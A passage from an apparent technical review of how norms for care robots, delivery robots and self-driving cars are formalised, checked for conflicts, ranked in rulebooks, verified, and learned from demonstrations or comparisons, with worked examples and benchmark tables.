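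*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) shows how two sensible rules can conflict. One rule requires a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within 4 minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case the robot must not call for 4 minutes. Suppose the robot finds a user on the floor who refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule then requires a call by minute 3, but the second forbids one before minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to 1 minute.

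More seriously, an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not call for help if the user had passed out. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. By examining the rule's wording, the engineers found that the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Two kinds of tool find such faults. One translates the rules into a notation for systems that react to events, then searches for sequences of events in which two rules cannot both be satisfied. It also finds redundant rules, which can be removed without permitting anything new. For example, "open the curtains within 30 minutes" is redundant if other rules already ensure that they open within 20. The other translates the whole rule set into logic and also checks whether the rules are too strict for the machine to do its job or too weak to prevent a harm that someone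 has listed.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, ran a tool of the second kind on nine projects with 233 rules in total. One project, SafeSCAD, manages the attention of a driver who shares control with an autonomous car. An engineer and two colleagues from non-technical fields had written 28 rules and checked them by hand. In about 42 seconds the tool found:

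| Fault in the SafeSCAD rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Conflicts that arise in particular situations | 8 |
| Redundant rules | 2 |
| Purposes of the system that the rules blocked | 2 |
| Listed harms that the rules failed to prevent | 4 |

The tool also raised one false alarm. In response to its findings, the team added six rules, refined nine, merged four and deleted two, and classed one problem as too complex. These results call for some caution because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. Still, a careful manual review had missed eight conflicts in 28 rules.

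Across the nine projects, the tool found 20 conflicts and 38 unprevented harms. It can find a conflict from the rules alone, but can find an unprevented harm only if somebody has described that harm first.

The tools' output can also be hard to follow. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) cut irrelevant measurements from the tool's explanations. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried the new version, and all four resolved problems faster. The trial was tiny, and the new version also completed code automatically, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

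### Rulebooks

Designers can rewrite rules to resolve conflicts they find in advance, but a machine on the street will meet others and must still act. Rulebooks handle these conflicts by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Every possible outcome gets a score for how badly it violates each rule, with zero for full compliance. If the rules form a single ranked list, the software compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and moves down the list only when they tie.

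Chang and colleagues describe a real conflict of this kind. A scooter rider fell out of a bike lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved into the lane to its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The car could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane. Under a rulebook that ranks collisions with people above lane keeping, the car should swerve, as long as swerving does not itself cause a collision.

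When rules are ranked, no gain in punctuality can justify breaking a higher rule, as it could in a points system. Chang and colleagues keep this property even when they convert a ranking into numbers. In one of their examples, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others combined.

Rulebooks also let the machine choose an action when every option is bad. On a narrow pavement where an absolute 1.0 m constraint permits no move, a rulebook might let the delivery robot pass at 0.9 m to avoid rolling into the road. The disputed value judgement is then how to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations should ideally set these priorities after public discussion.

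In one rulebook example, a car cannot stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would cause a crash with an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. This limits the company's liability, and many people would also think it fair. But the same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a minor one that was its own fault.

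To test whether such rankings match people's judgement, Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and used a ranking of them to choose between pairs of recorded paths in 92 scenarios. The ranking matched the majority of human judges 80.9% of the time, nearly as often as individual judges did, who typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. In one disagreement relevant to the delivery robot, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The ranking placed changing lanes to give them more space above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because it was the pedestrians who had come close to it.

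The wording of each rule matters as well as its rank. Suppose the rule is "keep 1.0 m clear" of pedestrians. One robot comes within 0.7 m of a pedestrian for a single reading, and another stays at 0.9 m for four readings. The first robot is worse if we compare their largest violations (0.3 m against 0.1 m), but the second is worse if we add up the violations across readings (0.4 m against 0.3 m). Both formulas are reasonable translations of the rule. In another test, Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, and this change reversed 69 of the ranking's choices.

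### Traffic law and its vague words

Traffic law looks like a promising source of formal rules because legislators have already written it down. Researchers have translated German motorway rules, rules for junctions and parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into various logics, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) recount in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. One group used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify its rule on safe distance. These efforts cover only selected rules. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive formal set in the literature, and in 2025 Manas and colleagues still described encoding an entire traffic code as arduous.

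German law generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking manoeuvres that a language model proposes, includes this rule among its checks. To make the rule checkable by a computer, an engineer has to turn "suddenly" into a rate of braking and choose a reaction time, which the law does not mention. The engineer also has to replace "generally" with a list of exceptions, perhaps including a few seconds' grace after another car cuts in. Words like "considerate", from Britain's draft principles, are even harder to define this precisely.

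Checking a draft formula against recorded traffic can expose a bad translation of the legal rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) notes that researchers often measure what share of real vehicles obey their formalised rules. If most ordinary drivers break a formula, either they are breaking the law or the formula is stricter than the law. A lawyer still has to look at the cases to tell which.

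### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their aim was a car that never causes a crash, which is more achievable than a car that is never in one. Its best-known rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

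d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the rear car takes t seconds to respond and might accelerate at a during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

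Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the engineers assume instead that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the distance falls to 32 m. The mathematics is sound in both cases, and the 8 m difference comes entirely from the assumption about how hard other drivers brake.

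IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model for automated vehicles must include, such as how fast they might go and how hard they might brake or accelerate. Like IEEE 7000, it leaves the numbers to each manufacturer.

The delivery robot needs the same kind of assumption, in this case about how fast pedestrians move. It has to start reacting at 4.6 m if an approaching pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, but at 7.0 m if the person jogs at 3 m/s. A robot that always used the longer distance would be safer, but it would hardly move on a busy pavement.

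### Checking an agent's decisions

Once a rule is formal, engineers can check whether a design will always follow it. A model checker is a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows and either confirms that the rule holds or produces a sequence that breaks it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for their care robot that inadvertently gave priority to finishing the current task. The checker returned a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call for help, which is a minute over the limit.

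In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to the decision-making program itself. They separated the part of the software that makes high-level choices from the part that controls continuous movement. The decision-making part stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so the checker can test what the program chooses under every combination of incoming beliefs. For the delivery robot, this method could prove that the program never chooses to advance when it believes a pedestrian is too close.

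The proof is about what the robot believes, so it covers bad choices by a robot that has seen a pedestrian, but not a robot that mistakes the pedestrian for a lamp post. It is still useful because, if a verified robot drives at someone and the model matches the software, investigators can rule out the decision logic and look at perception or the brakes.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) brings perception into the argument by giving each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under what conditions. Its example is a car's automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The software uses the middle of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, the radar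 and laser readings are within the permitted error of the true distance, so engineers can prove without running tests that the middle reading is too, however wrong the camera is.

Vin and colleagues then ran their simulated tests on the remaining conditions, such as snow or a narrow vehicle ahead. They obtained stronger probabilistic guarantees than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The result still depends on the sensor makers' guarantees and on a simulator that resembles real roads.

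### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, extends this approach to AI in general. It proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. ScenicProver has the same three parts on a small scale.

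Critics object that such a proof is only as reliable as the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model or measure the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it. For example, a proof about a modeled street that omits children, dogs and wet leaves might not hold on a real one.

A world model can be conservative without being accurate. For example, instead of predicting where a pedestrian will go, a model of the pavement can allow each person to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. A proof under that assumption covers everyone who stays within that limit. The model can also include probabilities, so that the proof gives an upper limit on risk. A runtime monitor can watch for events that the model excludes, such as a cyclist on the pavement at 6 m/s, and trigger a fallback.

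Cautious models work well for physical movement, where speeds and braking distances have known limits, although they make machines slow. They help less with gaps in the specification. A robot could be proved correct using a careful model of pedestrian movement and still block a kerb ramp, if the specification doesn't forbid it. For societal values, the specification is therefore weaker than the model.

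Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a version of the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at its launch in 2024. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted system that would check other AI systems against world models and specifications in areas such as electricity grids.

### Language models that draft formal rules

Formalising a legal code by hand takes experts years, so researchers have turned to language models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked one to translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rules came from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with such a line.

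In their method, the model first identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule is a duty, a ban or a permission. It then describes the scene in ordinary language, including facts the rule leaves out, and finally writes the code and a short explanation. For the overtaking rule, the code has to specify that the ban applies only to overtaking using the oncoming lane, because otherwise the code would forbid all overtaking on such a road.

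The staged method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. Showing the model 19 worked examples gave 12 correct translations, and showing it examples with the rules already in simplified English gave 11. A difference of three rules out of 20 is weak evidence that one method is better. All three methods used GPT-4.1, a model from spring 2025, and newer models may well do better.

The kind of error matters more than the exact score, because a wrong translation can still be valid Prolog, and the computer will then apply the wrong law without warning. In the overtaking example, the model supplied the background fact that roads with a solid white line have at least one lane in each direction. That is false of a motorway carriageway, where a solid line can mark the edge. The code was unaffected because it tests separately for an oncoming lane, but a reviewer could spot the mistaken assumption only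 because the method had made the model write it down.

Other uses of language models make errors easier to catch. Chang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn California crash reports into simulated scenarios, which took about 30 seconds each. Most needed only minor corrections, often to the vehicles' relative positions, which a person can check by watching the simulation. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a formal checker to find conflicts between SLEEC rules, and a language model to explain the results to non-specialists and help resolve the conflicts. A poor explanation may confuse someone, but the checker can retest any repaired rule.

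Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which models draft specifications and other tools check that each draft is grammatical and free of contradictions, traces back to a stated requirement, and fits the system's observed behaviour. A rule that is consistent but means the wrong thing could still pass most of these checks. Court decisions offer a more direct test, because an engineer could apply the translated rule to the facts of a case and see whether it gives the same verdict as the judge. A delivery company has no such collection of decided cases for "be considerate to pedestrians", so it would have to assemble its own, starting with the ramp on Forbes Avenue, and ask the people affected what the right answer was.

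## Learning constraints from human behaviour

A considerate person pushing a trolley along a pavement leaves more room beside a toddler than beside an adult who has noticed the trolley, and slows down where a wall leaves no room to step aside. Few people could write this down as a list of distances, but engineers could record someone pushing the trolley along the street a few dozen times and use software to try to infer the rule.

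Learned constraints are meant for norms that are easier to show than to write down. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any ground that would flip it over, a constraint that is hard to write by hand as a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) makes a similar point about uncomfortable manoeuvres in self-driving cars, where the limit depends partly on who is judging.

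### The constrained decision process and its inverse

Most of these methods describe the machine's job as a Markov decision process. This consists of states (such as where the robot and the pedestrians are), actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit, d. The machine then has to find the policy that

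maximises expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

Suppose each step that the delivery robot spends within 1.0 m of a pedestrian has a cost of 1. With d = 0, the robot must never come that close. With d = 20, it may do so for up to 20 steps per trip on average. Several of the benchmarks below use a limit of this second kind, which acts as a budget for violations.

The inverse problem is to infer which constraint would explain recorded behaviour, given a known or assumed reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, infers the reward instead. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple reward plus a hard constraint often describes behaviour more compactly than a reward alone. For example, "Get there quickly, and never hit a pedestrian" is easier to state than a reward that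 produces the same behaviour everywhere.

### Two routes past a bus queue

Scobee and Sastry's method looks for the ban that would make the recorded behaviour least surprising. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the routes with the highest reward:

P(route) = e^R ÷ Z

Here R is the route's total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes.

Suppose there are two ways past a bus queue. One brushes past the people waiting and takes 4 steps, and the other goes round them and takes 6. Each step has a reward of −1. If both routes are permitted, the probability that someone takes the long one is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.12. The probability that five people in a row take it is 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. If the short route is banned, the probability of taking the long one is 1. Five recordings of people going round the queue therefore favour the ban by about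 40,000 to 1. An engineer who initially gave the ban a one in a thousand chance should now put the odds at about 40 to 1 in its favour.

These odds depend on how much people care about saving steps. If each step had a reward of −0.5, the same recordings would favour the ban by only about 700 to 1. A single recording of someone squeezing past the queue would rule out the ban, however many others went round, because the method treats a banned route as impossible to take. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations with no violations, and list relaxing this requirement as future work.

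A real map has many possible bans, and the likelihood is always highest if the program bans everything the demonstrators did not do. To counter this, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests a penalty that grows with the number of bans. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds bans one at a time, each time picking the ban that eliminates the routes with the highest total probability without eliminating any recorded route. It stops when another ban would barely improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry prove that the bans chosen this way eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

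They first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. Its bans were all correct, but it missed one on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was in the bottom right-hand corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it were allowed. They then learned a reward from recordings of people crossing a clear floor, and applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on that floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but banned only some of the squares the obstacle covered, along with three squares of free floor.

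A table of discrete states only roughly describes a machine that moves continuously. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) showed, with a simulated pendulum, how to approximate continuous motion with such a table and then apply the inferred constraints to the original system.

### Learning one constraint from several tasks

If demonstrators never enter a certain square, it may be forbidden or just out of their way. In 2023 Kim and colleagues tackled this by using demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. Qadri and colleagues describe their method as a game between two programs, one looking for rewarding behaviour and the other for a constraint that penalises it:

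1. Start with a constraint that permits everything.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible while its cost under the current constraint stays within a small limit. This is the inner objective.
3. Choose a new constraint that charges these policies as much as possible and the demonstrators as little as possible, averaged over the tasks. This is the outer objective.
4. Return to step 2 with the new constraint.

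If J(π, c) is the total cost that constraint c charges policy π, the outer objective is to choose the c that maximises the average of

J(learner's policy, c) − J(demonstrator's policy, c).

Suppose one square lies beside the bus queue and another in a loading bay. On the first delivery, the robot's policy enters both squares and the demonstrator avoids both. On the second, the policy enters only the queue square and the demonstrator enters only the loading-bay square. A penalty of 1 for entering the queue square scores 1 on each delivery, for an average of 1. The same penalty for the loading-bay square scores 1 on the first delivery and −1 on the second, for an average of 0. The program therefore penalises the queue square. Both deliveries are needed for this result, because the two penalties score the same on the first.

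Qadri and colleagues prove that the set of states the game recovers tends to include every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid a violation, so it is often larger than the forbidden area.

### Learning without unsafe data

In the second step of the game, early policies will break the constraint because the program has not learned it yet. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a pavement. Some newer methods learn from a fixed set of recordings instead, but somebody still has to collect those recordings, including behaviour that may break the constraint.

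Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start with safe demonstrations and a known reward, and simulate the unsafe examples. Their program first uses the demonstrations to learn how the machine moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the controls at random and predicts what would have happened. It keeps the variants that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did, including an estimate of the reward still to come. If the demonstrator was doing as well as the constraint allowed, any better variant must have broken the constraint. A neural network learns to mark these variants as forbidden and the demonstrations as permitted.

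The network also learns from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. Roughly, if a small change of course would have increased the demonstrator's reward, a constraint probably prevented it.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in four simulated mazes. They scored each learned forbidden region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.71, while the main earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43 even though it also had data that might include violations. When a planner used the learned regions to steer through the mazes, it spent 4% to 9% of its time in truly forbidden areas, compared with 14% to about 20% for ICSDICE. Some of that time was due to the planner itself, which clipped corners in three of the mazes even when it had the true map.

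They also tested their method on five simulated robots with legs or similar moving parts, where it reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000. Three of the five tasks involved a trade-off between safety and reward.

The problem is easier when engineers know the form of the rule and only a number is missing, as with "keep at least x metres clear". For such cases, Zhang and colleagues used a separate method that needs only one demonstration. It estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The second error is about 32%, which would be about 30 cm on a 1.0 m clearance.

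### Asking people to compare

Demonstrations take skill and time, and a wheelchair user who can tell when a robot has come too close may not want to operate it. Li and colleagues instead infer constraints from comparisons. Their program takes pairs of recorded runs, labelled to show which run is preferable and whether each is safe. It produces a cost for each state and action, which a second program uses to train a policy.

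The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two costs into a probability. If one run has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 3, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 88% of the time. The model is good at ranking runs, but a constraint on average cost also depends on how bad the worst runs are. Suppose nine runs out of ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth, in which a collision leads to several more, has a cost of 100, so the average is 10. A model that gives the bad run a cost of 20 still ranks all ten correctly, but it puts the average at 2, so a robot with a limit of 5 would wrongly appear safe.

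Li and colleagues correct for this with what they call a dead zone. During training, an unsafe run has to score well above the threshold, not just slightly above it, and this stretches out the expensive end of the scale. They tested the method on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. Two of these tasks involve reaching a goal and pressing buttons while avoiding obstacles:

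| Method | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Button: cost (limit 40) | Button: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the true costs | 20.7 | 23.5 | 38.3 | 9.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 18.5 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 8.7 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 27.0 | 24.3 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| RLSF, an earlier method with yes-or-no costs | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 | −2.0 |

The standard model broke both limits, and RLSF was so cautious that it achieved little. The new method also stayed within its limits in two simulated motorway tasks. However, its performance depends on the size of its dead zone. On the goal task, a dead zone twice as large made the robot overcautious, and a much smaller one helped only slightly.

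The method also assumes that the labels are free of mistakes and inconsistencies. Judgements about conduct in traffic rarely are, and the people who compared driving paths for Chang and colleagues did not always agree. Because the constraint applies to average cost, a robot that satisfies it may still come too close to somebody on a particular trip.

### Learning safe behaviour without a stated constraint

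In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) learn a policy directly, without first inferring the constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward the robot can expect after taking it. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. The less a state resembles them, the more a penalty replaces the ordinary reward. Training also discourages SafeQIL from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than one from a matching demonstration. This is meant to guide the robot back to familiar states when it leaves them, without forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do.

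People gave the demonstrations by steering simulated robots with a keyboard, 40 times for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with a policy trained on reward alone and with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each cell gives the cost, then the reward.

| Task | Human demonstrators | Reward alone | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
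| Reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 |

SafeQIL violated constraints less than training on reward alone did on every task. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but it failed at the task itself on two of those three. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another baseline, learns how likely each action is to be safe, and it was less safe than SafeQIL on every task. Results for the button task varied widely between training runs. The human demonstrators never broke a constraint, and none of the programs that learned from them came close to that on all four tasks.

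Li and colleagues got much nearer to their safety limits on similar tasks, probably in part because their program learned from runs labelled as unsafe, while SafeQIL had only good examples. SafeQIL also leaves engineers with less to inspect. They can plot a learned cost or a map of forbidden states, question it or give it to a runtime monitor, but a policy only shows what the robot will do.

### Combining demonstrations with written rules

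Some norms, such as "never wait on a kerb ramp", are easy to write down, so there is no reason to risk learning them wrongly. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) takes such rules as given and learns the rest of the task from demonstrations. The result is an automaton, a diagram of stages connected by arrows. Each arrow stands for an event, such as reaching a kerb, and has a probability based on how often the demonstrators followed it.

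The program first represents each demonstration as a branch of a tree. It then merges stages that look alike, producing an automaton that also accepts sequences nobody demonstrated. Merging too freely can create unsafe sequences, so Watanabe and colleagues also turn the written rules into an automaton and label each stage of the tree with the corresponding state of this rule automaton. The program may merge two stages only if their labels match. If the demonstrations obey the rules, so does the original tree, and each permitted merge preserves this, so the finished automaton cannot accept a sequence that breaks the rules.

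One test used five demonstrations on a grid, where a robot had to reach a charging station but was not allowed to charge while wet. After entering water, it had to dry off by crossing a carpet or spending ten steps on empty ground. With aggressive merging, the ordinary algorithm learned to reach the charger but not to dry off first. With the same setting, the new version learned a small automaton that followed the rule. Removing unsafe sequences after learning also worked but produced a larger automaton with less accurate probabilities.

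The researchers also tried the method on a robot arm that mixed cocktails beside a person who sometimes borrowed the bottles. A written rule specified which liquor to add last, and three demonstrations showed the preferred order for the others. The robot worked around the interruptions and followed the rule.

This guarantee is stronger than any the other methods offer, but it covers only the rules that somebody wrote and the events that the robot recognises. Planning is also slow when several other agents are moving. Calculating the possible trade-offs took 27 minutes in a grid with two other agents, far fewer than the number of people on a busy pavement.

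### Learning what people value

The methods described so far learn what a machine must not do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to learn the values behind people's choices. One part of the method learns what each value means in a given setting, on the assumption that everyone agrees on this meaning. It uses expert comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, to produce a reward function for each value. The other part uses each person's choices to infer how much weight they give each value.

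In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through the city centre and a longer one by motorway:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, even though the city route is more efficient. If efficiency had three times the weight, the city route would total −7.4 and the motorway −7.5, and the driver would go through the city. One choice therefore gives only a range for the weights, and many choices are needed to narrow it down. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate the approach in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

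This approach suits preferences better than constraints because the weights allow one value to compensate for another. A delivery robot could use learned weights to choose among routes that already keep 1.0 m clear. The assumption that people agree on what a value means is also doubtful, as the British workshops on "careful and competent" driving showed.

### How far the tests are from a pavement

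| Method | Learns from | Produces | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Demonstrations without violations | List of bans | Simulated grid; 16 people walking round an obstacle |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safe demonstrations | Map of forbidden states | Simulated mazes and robots |
| Li and colleagues | Comparisons and safety labels | Cost for each action | Simulated robots and driving; a language model |
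| Papadopoulos and Vouros | 40 human demonstrations per task | Policy only | Four simulated robot tasks |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Demonstrations and written rules | Automaton | Simulated grids; a robot arm |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Expert comparisons and people's choices | Meanings and weights of values | Two simulations |

Except for those from the 16 volunteers and the robot arm, these results come from simulation, where researchers know the true constraint and can count every violation. On a street, nobody knows the true limit for what counts as too close, so engineers could not calculate most of the scores above.

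The first four methods in the table also assume that the goal is known. This is true of a simulated robot, whose designers wrote its reward, but a pedestrian may walk round a bus queue to look in a shop window. Suppose the window is worth 2 points to the people in the two-route example. Both routes then have a total reward of −4, so each has a probability of one half, and five recordings of the long route favour a ban by 32 to 1 instead of 40,000 to 1. A program whose reward leaves out the window would still report 40,000 to 1.

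Even the lower violation rates would be high for a machine among people. A delivery robot that was too close to pedestrians 4% of the time would be too close for 24 seconds of a ten-minute trip. None of the tests had a machine pass real pedestrians on a street, so they provide no evidence about whether people would find the learned distances acceptable.

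## What a learned constraint captures and where it fails

Suppose an expert operator steers the delivery robot by remote control and never lets it come within 1.0 m of a pedestrian. Under ideal conditions, a program trained on recordings of these trips would learn the larger region that Qadri and colleagues identified, rather than the rule "keep at least 1.0 m clear". The size of that region depends on how well that robot brakes and steers.

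### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The failure set contains the states in which the machine has already broken the constraint, such as every state with the robot 0.9 m from someone. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every other state from which worst-case disturbances, such as wind, could cause a violation whatever the machine does. A state includes speed as well as position, so a robot 1.5 m from a pedestrian may be outside the tube when crawling and inside it at full speed.

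Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma that if two experts pursue the same goal, and one avoids only the failure set while the other avoids the whole tube, the same policies are best for both. An expert who enters the tube is bound to end up in the failure set, so an expert who never fails never enters the tube. Conversely, the tube contains the failure set, so an expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set. Recordings of faultless driving therefore cannot show which of the two regions the expert meant to avoid.

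The theorem establishes which region the learning program returns, assuming that the expert never breaks the constraint and that the program solves every optimisation problem perfectly. It also assumes that the expert and the program's policy both maximise reward plus an entropy bonus for varied behaviour, which gives every permitted route at least a small probability.

The program starts with a constraint that permits everything, so its first policy visits every state occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The program then looks for the score that best separates the two sets of visits, which for a state s is

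c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) ÷ ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. Inside the tube ρ_expert is zero, so the score is infinite and the program forbids the state. If the learner visits a state outside the tube twice as often as the expert, the score is only log 2, or about 0.69. The states with infinite scores are exactly the tube, and the program finds them in a single round.

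The least realistic assumption is that the expert visits every safe state, since no human operator will cover a whole street at every speed. Demonstrations of several tasks make the assumption easier to satisfy, because only the combined recordings have to cover the safe states.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. They collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and calculated the true tubes separately on a grid of 8 million states. The learned region resembled the tube for both cars and was larger for the less agile one. The researchers attribute the errors in the learned region to safe areas that the demonstrations covered poorly.

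For the agile car, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies often used agile machines, which made these methods appear to recover the failure set. Their experiment covers one kind of simulated vehicle and one obstacle, so the proof is the main support for the general claim.

### The same constraint on a heavier robot

Suppose the delivery robot approaches a standing pedestrian head-on and has no room to steer round them. Leaving out reaction time, the last distance at which it can start braking and still keep its clearance is

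1.0 + v² ÷ 2b,

where v is its speed and b its braking rate. A heavier robot with the same brakes slows down less quickly, which changes the answer:

| Speed | Robot that brakes at 1.0 m/s² | Heavier robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 1.25 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.125 m | 3.25 m |

A program that learns perfectly from the lighter robot's recordings would forbid being closer than 2.125 m to a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, which is correct for that robot. Suppose the company copies this constraint to the heavier robot and has it brake at 2.125 m. The heavier robot needs 2.25 m to stop, so it crosses the 1.0 m line at about 1.1 m/s and hits the pedestrian at about 0.35 m/s.

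However, if the heavier robot's planner accounts for the robot's own braking performance and treats the learned region as forbidden, it correctly starts braking at 3.25 m. Qadri and colleagues analyse this form of transfer, with a policy optimised afresh for the new machine, and the problem they find is excess caution. If the lighter robot used the heavier one's constraint, for example, it would have to start braking at 3.25 m, over a metre earlier than necessary. The borrowed region may also be so large that no permitted route remains.

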